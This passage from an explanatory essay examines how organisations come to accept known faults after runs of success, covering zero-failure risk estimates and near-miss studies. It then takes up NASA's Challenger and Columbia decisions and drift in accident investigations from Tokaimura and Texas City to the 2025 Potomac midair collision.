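Even those years may contain few real trials. After the operators stopped testing the gas detector, 250 mornings passed safely. If no gas leaked on any of them, the record would be the same whether or not the detector worked. For a protective device, n is the number of times it was needed. In the plant with three layers of protection, where pressure surged fifty times a year, a year without a burst rules out only burst rates above about 6 per cent per surge, far higher than the one in a million the designers had promised.

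### When success should change people's minds

A run of successes does provide some evidence about risk. The 12 per cent figure was the highest risk that the shuttle's record allowed, and it need not be taken as the best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a reasonable estimate after n trials without a failure, which gives 1 in 60 for the shuttle. They object that comparing procedures by their worst-case limits requires excessive amounts of data to show that a new procedure is an improvement. A plant that compared its procedures this way could never drop a useless test.

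Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the estimate should also draw on what people knew beforehand. Their example is a new contrast agent, which is injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The Rule of Three gives a limit of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nobody had reason to think the new one so dangerous. Winkler and his colleagues started from an expected risk equal to the old agent's, allowed for the possibility that it was several times higher, and arrived at an estimate of 0.022 per cent and a 95 per cent limit of 0.11 per cent.

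For the shuttle, a simple version of this method starts from the record of earlier solid rockets, which someone might treat as equivalent to one failure in 25 flights. Adding the shuttle's 24 successes makes one failure in 49, which roughly halves the estimated risk. Bringing the estimate down to 1 in 100,000 would take another 99,951 successes. The starting estimate is a matter of judgement, and someone with good reasons for a lower one would also end with a lower one. NASA's managers would have needed to find such reasons in something other than the flights.

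Learning from success is therefore reasonable when the trials are numerous and similar to what comes next, and when they used the thing people rely on. Recording more than the final outcome also helps. Feynman observed that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should produce an almost endless string of perfect flights, whereas a more dangerous one would show troubles and near failures early. The shuttle had lost no crews, but O-rings had been damaged on seven of 23 flights, which was enough to estimate a damage rate. NASA knew about the damage and came to regard it as acceptable.

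### How people judge a lucky escape

Several experiments have tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. In one, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Both the students and the NASA participants gave the manager credit for luck.

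In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested whether near misses also affected people's own choices. In one, everyone received the same failure data, but only one group read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. In another, students managed a series of daily operations, weighing possible wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on the results.

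Dillon and Tinsley found that participants in the near-miss group felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have made their choice rational, since they had extra evidence that things might turn out well. Dillon and Tinsley suggested that the feeling of danger comes from associations and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, offers another explanation: people neglect the general failure rate when they have details of a particular case.

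The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. When participants saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect weakened or reversed, and they took more precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise. Many near misses can be interpreted either way, as the relief valve's openings could in the plant with three layers of protection.

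Pilots make similar judgements about one another. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, gave 142 pilots fictional accounts of pilots who took off in doubtful weather and were not qualified to fly on instruments. The accounts began identically, but the pilot then either had an uneventful flight, flew into cloud and managed to turn back, or flew into cloud and crashed. The readers thought that the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those who landed without incident, although the decision to take off was the same.

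The readers judged pilots who entered cloud and escaped much like pilots who never met it. This makes it hard to defend their judgments on the grounds that a crash is evidence of how bad the weather was, because entering cloud is evidence of the same kind. They judged the decision by its outcome and ignored the part of the story that showed how much luck the outcome had required.

Most of these readers flew small aircraft and had limited experience, and Walmsley warned against applying the results to pilots in general (Dolan, 2019, *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*). A later study of 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments also found the bias, according to PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*.

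### From scenarios to organisations

A volunteer who reads a paragraph and makes a choice in an experiment is in a very different position from a manager at NASA or a gas plant. The manager works in an organisation with records, review meetings and specialists who can object. Unlike the volunteer, the manager also has schedules and budgets to meet, which create a motive to read a near miss as a success. Dillon notes in *Close encounters* that nobody has established what happens when some members of a group have had alarming near misses and others reassuring ones.

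The evidence on individuals is also mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed insurance supply and demand when people had to anticipate others' behavior, but did not change how individuals valued insurance on their own. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which missed them and hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about evacuating.

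Direct evidence from a hazardous organisation is scarcer. The business professor Peter Madsen and his colleagues studied anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), people at NASA were less likely to report near misses in periods when the organisation put less emphasis on safety. The study concerned reporting, so it does not establish that near misses led NASA to take more risks. It does suggest a further problem with clean records, since near misses may go unreported when managers most need to know about them.

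## Why did NASA keep flying with known faults before Challenger and Columbia?

The faults that destroyed Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 both appeared within the shuttle's first two flights, and NASA knew about them. Its engineers repeatedly examined the damage after a landing, explained why the shuttle had survived it, and cleared the next launch.

### How much erosion was acceptable

The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the Challenger accident, traced the O-ring problem back to 1977. Each booster joint had a primary O-ring and a backup, and the designers did not expect hot gas to reach either one. In 1977, engineers at Morton Thiokol pumped water into a booster case to test its strength. The joint opened under pressure, although their analysis had predicted it would close. If it opened far enough, the backup ring could lose contact with the metal.

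Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a January 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later, but the Commission found no reply.

Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. Over the next four years the damage got worse, and the reasons for continuing to fly changed with it. In the table, field joints connect the segments of a booster, and nozzle joints attach the nozzle to the booster's base.

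| Flight | What inspectors found | Why NASA kept flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a field joint's primary ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) | The next flight's readiness review did not consider the damage |
| February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
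| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | The rings were exposed only briefly and had a backup |
| April 1985 | A nozzle joint's primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | A leak test had missed a bad seal, and a higher test pressure would catch the next one |
| October 1985 | Soot in two field joints and erosion in a nozzle joint | Nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review for the next flight |

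Any O-ring erosion had been a departure from the design until the 1984 decision permitted a certain amount, with a margin of about 5 per cent between the worst erosion engineers expected and the worst they had tested. In April 1985 erosion reached almost twice the calculated maximum, but engineers kept using the calculation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that it applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that such a result should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints too.

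NASA's stated reason in early 1985, that the rings had a backup, contradicted its own records. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup might not work once the joint opened. NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Its rules required a waiver for such a part, and a headquarters official signed one about a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases. More than five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as having a backup.

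The leak test meant to make the joints safer made damage to them more common. After assembling a booster, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check the seal. The putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a leak, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through them onto the rings. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Mulloy told the Commission he had known the test could cause the damage. NASA kept the higher pressure because it wanted to be sure that the rings themselves were sealing.

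After the O-ring damage of April 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which barred launches until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a letter proposing to close the O-ring problem, although his task force was still looking for a repair. When the Commission's chairman asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but that staff entered the closure by mistake, so the constraint did not come up at the readiness review for Challenger's last flight.

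### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, argued that cold would make the rings slower to seal. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

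George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty.

During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then settled on a recommendation to launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much material as the worst case so far and still seal, and that if it didn't, the backup would seal before the joint had opened far. This second argument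 depended on a ring sealing quickly, but the engineers had been warning that cold would slow the rings down.

Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not report the dispute to the officials who would make the final decision. Mulloy later said it should be settled at his own level because launching in the cold broke no launch rule and needed no waiver.

### Foam from the fuel tank

The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam from the fuel tank to hit the orbiter, but foam hit it from the first flight. In *Changing NASA* (2006), Vaughan points out that planners had expected the forces of launch and flight to damage the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them. Staff therefore treated foam damage as a maintenance job from the start. Vaughan found no trail of worried memos about the foam like the one about the O-rings.

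Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists seven foam strikes of the kind that destroyed Columbia, beginning in June 1983. NASA dismissed the third, in June 1992, as an "accepted risk", and the fourth and fifth went unnoticed. NASA did not label the sixth, in October 2002, an in-flight anomaly. The seventh hit Columbia's left wing on 16 January 2003.

This time NASA had 16 days before the shuttle was due to return, and film of the foam strike circulated widely within the agency. Some engineers wanted satellite images of the wing, but managers turned them down for not using the proper channels. Taking the pictures would also have meant turning the orbiter, which would have prolonged the mission and probably delayed a later one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the managers' belief that foam could not harm the orbiter and the need to keep to the schedule had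 outweighed the engineers' concerns. It also described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

### Vaughan's three layers

Vaughan explains both accidents by three layers of NASA's organisation that reinforced one another. The innermost is the repeated acceptance of anomalies, which she called the normalization of deviance, with each acceptance setting a precedent for the next. Almost every flight produced anomalies somewhere on the shuttle, so one more did not stand out at the time as it does in hindsight.

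The evidence also arrived in a confusing order. Vaughan classifies the signals as mixed, weak or routine. A signal was mixed when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, so engineers could believe they had fixed the problem. For instance, two flights with no damage followed the O-ring erosion of August 1984. A signal was weak when the damage was unusual but the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. The January 1985 flight fits this description, since Thiokol thought the cold had made the damage more likely and noted that the flight had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Signals became routine when damage appeared so often that people thought it meant the machine was working as predicted. Nozzle erosion had reached that point by late 1985.

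NASA made these decisions within what she calls a culture of production. It had promised frequent, affordable flights on budgets that the White House and Congress controlled, and it needed to meet its schedule to keep its funding. Its managers stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but they did not find the time or money to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

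The outermost layer is structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem without anyone concealing it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan maintains that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, and that what mattered was how they judged the risk. This goes too far for the O-rings, because several senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known important facts, and NASA's former chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign had he known the backup was unreliable. But headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which concluded that it was still safe to fly.

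### Why the reviews approved each flight

NASA had a formal process for catching such problems, the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and three levels of NASA managers then examined it in turn, ending at headquarters. Vaughan calls the process adversarial and open to objections from anyone, yet the reviewers accepted the known faults each time.

One reason is that the upper levels depended on project staff for their data. In February 1985, Marshall's managers heard an 18-page analysis of the January damage, which listed low temperature as a concern. The version that reached headquarters was a single chart that left out temperature and cited the 1984 decision. Officials there could check that the damage fell within limits they had already approved, but they could not test those limits.

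Marshall also did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme, testified that the erosion therefore never entered the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight. As erosion became more frequent, it became less likely to come up in the reviews.

NASA's safety staff could have provided an independent check, but the Rogers Commission found, in its chapter on safety, that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983 NASA had also dropped a requirement for Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to Houston, because the reporting seemed unproductive now that the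 shuttle was "operational". Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of quality, admitted that his staff had the figures on O-ring damage and that the problem would have been obvious if anyone had put them together.

These people mostly followed NASA's rules. The waivers of 1983 and 1985 were official procedures, and the people who signed them had the authority to do so. In Vaughan's view, following the rules made matters worse, because staff who had completed every required step believed they had done everything possible for safety. One exception was that Marshall did not report its launch constraint to Houston, as it should have, although the Commission also complained that NASA had scattered its reporting requirements across many documents and that people disagreed about which applied.

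### Reforms that did not last

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and resume flights. It moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters, brought astronauts into management, began recording anomalies so that staff could follow trends, and let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review. Most of the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or retired early.

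NASA never carried out the Rogers Commission's central safety reform as recommended. The Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. Vaughan adds that these organisations still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

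Other reforms were undone in the 1990s. In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle's costs, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Commission and created a bloated safety programme. In 1994, the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the International Space Station must come out of the human space flight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. Over about a decade, the shuttle's funding lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002.

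In 1995, a committee advising NASA called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended cutting back safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA's safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed the committee's main advice and handed much of the work, including some safety inspections, to a single contractor. In 1996 it also returned control of the programme to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle programme at headquarters, warned that this would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger, and resigned when he lost the argument.

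Some of these cuts may have been harmless. A 1994 review found that NASA had made the early cuts mainly through efficiencies that did not significantly affect the programme. Vaughan also warns that people looking back overlook any accidents the reforms prevented during the 87 flights between the two disasters.

Still, the Board found that by 2003 NASA again had schedule pressure, safety staff who did not speak up and too little concern about unexpected damage. Vaughan thinks the Commission did not address some of the causes. It blamed managers and procedures and criticised NASA for taking on more flights than it could support, but it did not trace the shortage of money to the White House and Congress or identify NASA's culture as a cause. New managers therefore faced the same pressures as the old ones. Once the shuttle had to supply the space station, a delay to one launch also delayed the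 station's construction.

Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Changing NASA*, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. The safety office's lack of authority, the budget cuts and the return of control to Houston do not depend on her interpretation.

### Did the managers know the risk?

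*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Rogers Commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew and launched anyway would have knowingly risked the crew's lives, whereas Vaughan describes managers who should have known but had come to believe the joints were safe enough.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that managers fully understood the engineers' warnings but gambled on a possible accident because a redesign was certain to disrupt the schedule. Thiokol's summary of the January 1985 damage listed the resolution as "accept risk". That July, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, people could die. Three weeks later, the headquarters briefing described the lack of a good backup seal in the field joints as "most critical" but still recommended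 flying. Two NASA officials said that the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied the connection. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned them in 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor.

The Commission found that in the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight, neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the O-ring erosion was critical. They thought they had ample margin, which counts against the idea that they knowingly gambled. Witnesses had an obvious motive to say so after seven deaths, but the Commission also relied on correspondence from before the accident, and the argument about the 0.090-inch limit was on paper by March 1984. The managers' willingness to stop flights for a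 cracked fuel duct also suggests that they did not put schedule above every danger, although they might still have gambled on a fault that nobody could prove was deadly. A note from before the launch in which a manager called the risk unacceptable and then approved it would be much stronger evidence of a gamble than anything above.

Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents*, raised a different objection, that Vaughan blamed culture when she should have blamed power. He argued that engineers who protest against a launch do not see the danger as normal, and that they lose because other people have the authority to overrule them. The engineers' accounts of the teleconference support him. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, and that nobody asked for his view when the managers wrote their final recommendation. Lund recalled that Thiokol had always had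 to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that on this night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Mason and Lund remembered the managers' final discussion as calm and rational, which is compatible with Boisjoly's account, since the engineers had stopped talking by then.

The decisions after Columbia's launch also fit Perrow's explanation. Managers again expected engineers to prove the danger with data, although, according to Vaughan, the managers' own confidence rested on one influential person's opinion. If managers had simply been following a cultural norm of relying on hard data, they should have applied it to their own view too.

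Power explains less about the years before the Challenger launch. Until January 1986, the engineers who later objected had mostly gone along with the flights. Boisjoly told the Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly within past experience. Even the 53°F limit that Thiokol's engineers defended was the temperature of the coldest flight they had already accepted, and soot had passed the primary rings on that flight. Seven weeks before he argued against the launch at the Kennedy Space Center, Allan McDonald had signed the request to close the O-ring problem. Engineers were also on both sides of the dispute. Marshall's engineers had criticized the joint in the 1970s while Thiokol's defended it, and during the teleconference Hardy's advisers at Marshall agreed with him.

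Foam loss is the clearest evidence for Vaughan's theory, because NASA accepted it for two decades without having to repeatedly overrule worried engineers. Her theory best explains why both faults remained on the last flights, but Perrow's better explains why the final warnings failed. Vaughan partly accepts this, since she criticises the Rogers Commission for overlooking managers' power over engineers.

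At the end of the teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke up. Boisjoly still disagreed but saw no point in doing more. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

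## What have investigations found in other hazardous industries?

NASA's engineers inspected the O-rings after each flight and argued about what they found. Organisations in other industries have lost safeguards with much less discussion. In some cases nobody examined the evidence stored in a recorder or database, and in others a regulator had approved each change.

### A check that two pilots no longer did

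On 31 May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the flight controls locked. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still to prevent wind damage while the aircraft is parked.

The engine-start checklist required the pilots to release the gust lock, which holds the controls still while an aircraft is parked, but they left it on. The next checklist required them to move the controls and confirm that they were free, which would have revealed the mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined data from an onboard recorder and reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98 per cent of their previous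 175 take-offs.

Hardly anyone else was in a position to notice. The two men flew almost exclusively with each other, and no stand-in had replaced either of them for more than a year. One of them was the chief pilot, whose job included making sure the company's pilots followed procedures. Under the operations manual, pilots who wilfully ignored procedures could lose their jobs. The company did not analyse its flight data. It had passed two outside safety audits, but the auditor in 2012 watched no flights because there were none that day.

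The NTSB thought procedural drift had "likely" played a role. Pilots who repeat a check for years without ever finding a fault may come to see it as less important. Pilots at a large airline regularly fly with colleagues they have never met, so they have to work in a standard way, whereas two pilots who always fly together can drift together. "Likely" is appropriate because the recorder showed a settled habit but not how it began. If these two pilots had never done the check properly, their rule-breaking was not drift.

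The pilots may also have tried an unofficial technique that night. Some Gulfstream pilots knew that if the gust lock handle stuck, they could free it by cutting hydraulic pressure to the controls. Tests confirmed that this worked on a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft. About six seconds after the captain first said the lock was on, one of the pilots operated the valve that cuts the pressure. By then the aircraft was moving at about 150 knots, and the force of the air on the tail was probably holding the lock in place. The crew could have stopped on the paved surface if they had braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds of the captain's remark. They took about 10 seconds to brake and another four to reduce power.

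The missed check would probably have done no harm if another safeguard had worked. Gulfstream had fitted an interlock to stop the throttles moving more than 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, and the pilots' habit of skipping the check left the aircraft dependent on it. The interlock had never worked as intended. When the NTSB tested nine other aircraft of the same type, the throttles moved three to four times as far, which could give the engines nearly enough power for take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the interlock after reviewing engineering drawings, without a functional test.

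The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out how often other crews skipped the flight-control check before takeoff. The association reported its findings in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016).

### Maintenance intervals that grew with each approval

At Alaska Airlines, a mechanic could follow the maintenance schedule exactly and still grease the jackscrew, a critical part of MD-80 series airliners, about a quarter as often as mechanics did in 1985. The jackscrew was a long threaded screw in the tail that turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, which helps control whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads wore away with use. Grease slowed the wear, and mechanics periodically measured how loosely the screw fitted to judge how much thread remained.

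The NTSB's 2002 report on the loss of Flight 261 traced how both safeguards, greasing the jackscrew and measuring its wear, weakened. In 1985, the airline greased the jackscrew every 700 flight hours. The interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996, the airline changed it to eight months with no limit on hours, or about 2,550 hours in practice. For most of this time, greasing was part of a general maintenance check, so spacing out those checks also spaced out the greasing. The interval between wear measurements grew from 5,000 hours to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours. The FAA accepted these changes.

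In September 1997, mechanics measured the wear on the nut of the aircraft that later crashed and found it exactly at the permitted limit. One shift planned to replace the nut, but a later shift repeated the measurement, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. The next measurement was not due until March 2000. On 31 January 2000, the nut's remaining threads gave way and the aircraft dived into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard. At the 1985 interval, mechanics would have measured the wear again long before the crash.

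The longer intervals were only part of the reason the threads stripped. The NTSB found no sign of effective grease on the working part of the screw and concluded that the airline had not lubricated it adequately. The long gap between greasings made a missed or careless greasing more dangerous, and the long gap between measurements meant that nobody discovered the resulting wear. The designers had also provided nothing to hold the stabiliser if the threads failed.

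Dekker's main example of drift does not fit the usual definition well, because the airline rewrote the procedure instead of departing from it. Someone approved each version, and over successive revisions the schedule moved further from the original. Nobody at the airline ever had to decide whether 2,550 hours was a safe replacement for 700, because each proposal started from the interval already in force.

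### An unauthorised method in the company manual

Workers at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, also followed a rewritten procedure, but the regulator had never seen it. If enough enriched uranium collects in a compact shape, it can start a nuclear chain reaction, a condition called criticality. To prevent this, the plant operator JCO's licence limited workers to processing 2.4 kilograms of the more highly enriched uranium at a time. It also required them to pass the solution through tall, narrow vessels, from which neutrons escape too easily to sustain a reaction.

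The committee that investigated the accident for Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission found that workers had started dissolving uranium powder in stainless-steel buckets instead of the approved vessel. This was quicker, and in 1996 the company added the method to its own manual without asking the regulator. From then on, workers who used a bucket were following their employer's instructions but breaking the terms of the licence. Management had approved this shortcut, unlike the "black books" that Reason described.

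One batch in a bucket was a safe amount, and the method had caused no accident, but workers could empty a bucket into any vessel. In September 1999, three workers preparing fuel for an experimental reactor wanted to mix several batches evenly. They went beyond even the company's manual and poured the solution into a wide precipitation tank surrounded by a jacket of cooling water. The water reflected escaping neutrons back into the tank. On 30 September, when the tank held about 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit, a chain reaction began. It continued for about 20 hours, until workers drained the jacket. Two of the three men died of radiation sickness.

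The investigators found that the men had not been properly trained about criticality. They could see that the tank made mixing easier, but they had little way of knowing why the licence required narrow vessels. Each earlier change had removed part of the protection without visible effect, and the last one crossed a physical threshold without warning.

### Start-ups that went outside the written limits

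When operators at BP's Texas City refinery started up a distillation tower, they habitually filled it above the level set in the written procedure, which was about the middle of the level gauge's range. They did this to avoid letting the level fall so low that flow to a furnace stopped, which could damage the furnace. The gauge covered only about the bottom 10 feet of the 170-foot tower, so operators could not tell how high the liquid was once it rose past that point.

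The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the accident, found that most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years had produced abnormally high liquid levels and pressures. The refinery's computers had recorded these levels and pressures, but BP had not investigated the start-ups as near misses. Operators knew from experience that they could overfill the tower and bring it back under control. Managers had not updated the start-up procedure to deal with the problem operators were trying to avoid.

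On 23 March 2005, operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A high-level alarm did not sound, and the gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into an old vent stack that released the liquid into the open air, where its vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit, and injured 180 other people.

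Habitual overfilling explains why a rising level did not alarm the operators at first, but not the faulty instruments, the position of the trailers or BP's failure to replace the vent stack with a flare that would have burned the vapour safely. The CSB also found that the operators were probably exhausted, having worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Following the level limit that day would probably have prevented the explosion, but operators had ignored the limit on earlier days without an explosion.

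### Close encounters that nobody added up

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that crossed the approach to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways.

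Route 4 had a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport, and many Army pilots believed that this kept them clear of landing aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath. The gap was even smaller further out over the river, and the chart did not limit how far from the shore a helicopter could fly. One experienced Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times. It had "never even crossed his mind" that the route and the landing traffic might conflict. Whenever he met such traffic, a controller had told him to wait until the aircraft had landed, but no written procedure required this.

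The main safeguard was therefore separation by air traffic control. Controllers normally had to keep a helicopter and an airliner at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. They could drop this requirement if the helicopter's pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and took responsibility for avoiding it, which is called visual separation. Visual separation kept traffic moving at a crowded airport and became the usual way to handle helicopters. A tower manager described a "make it work" mentality among controllers.

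Pilots were supposed to see an aircraft before requesting visual separation, but an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. Inspectors who visited the tower in November 2024 heard controllers tell landing aircraft that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter crews had said so. The NTSB concluded that reliance on visual separation had led to "a drift in operating practices" among controllers and helicopter crews.

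Plenty of data showed how close the aircraft were coming. FAA analysts produced these counts for commercial airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings:

| Separation | Number of encounters |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
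| Less than 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 210 |

The counts come from radar and do not show how many of these crews could see each other, so they are not all near misses. But a separate analysis found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

The people who needed this information mostly did not have it. The Army collected no flight data of this kind from its helicopters and did not take part in the national programme for sharing it. The airline had no access to the radar counts. Helicopter operators often did not know that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The FAA had the data, but before the accident it did not routinely add up the encounters. One of its automated systems flagged 874 encounters around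 the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly for broken regulations and classed none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

One statistic that looked reassuring could not reflect the risk where Route 4 crossed the final approach to runway 33. Per 10,000 flights, airliners near Washington received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid another aircraft, compared with a national average of 21.7. The equipment does not give these instructions close to the ground, and airliners at that crossing were too low to receive them.

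Some controllers had seen the danger much earlier. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group and, according to its members, proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach. One member recalled being told that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no written record of the proposal or a reply. In 2022 the group suggested marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office left them off because its rules reserved such markings for hazards on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the chart every year but could not produce records of the reviews.

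On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He told the Black Hawk's crew about the airliner when it was about 6.5 nautical miles away and its lights were among those of several others. The instructor pilot reported it in sight and asked for visual separation, almost certainly without having identified the right aircraft. Shortly before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone aboard the helicopter was briefly pressing a transmit button, which blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was above its maximum permitted altitude, partly because the Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

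The NTSB called the gap between the rule and everyday practice "normalization of deviance", but it is closer to what Snook meant by practical drift. Vaughan's term fits the close encounters better, though only partly, because the controllers recognised the danger and kept raising it, while most of the FAA's managers never examined the pattern closely enough to need to explain it away.

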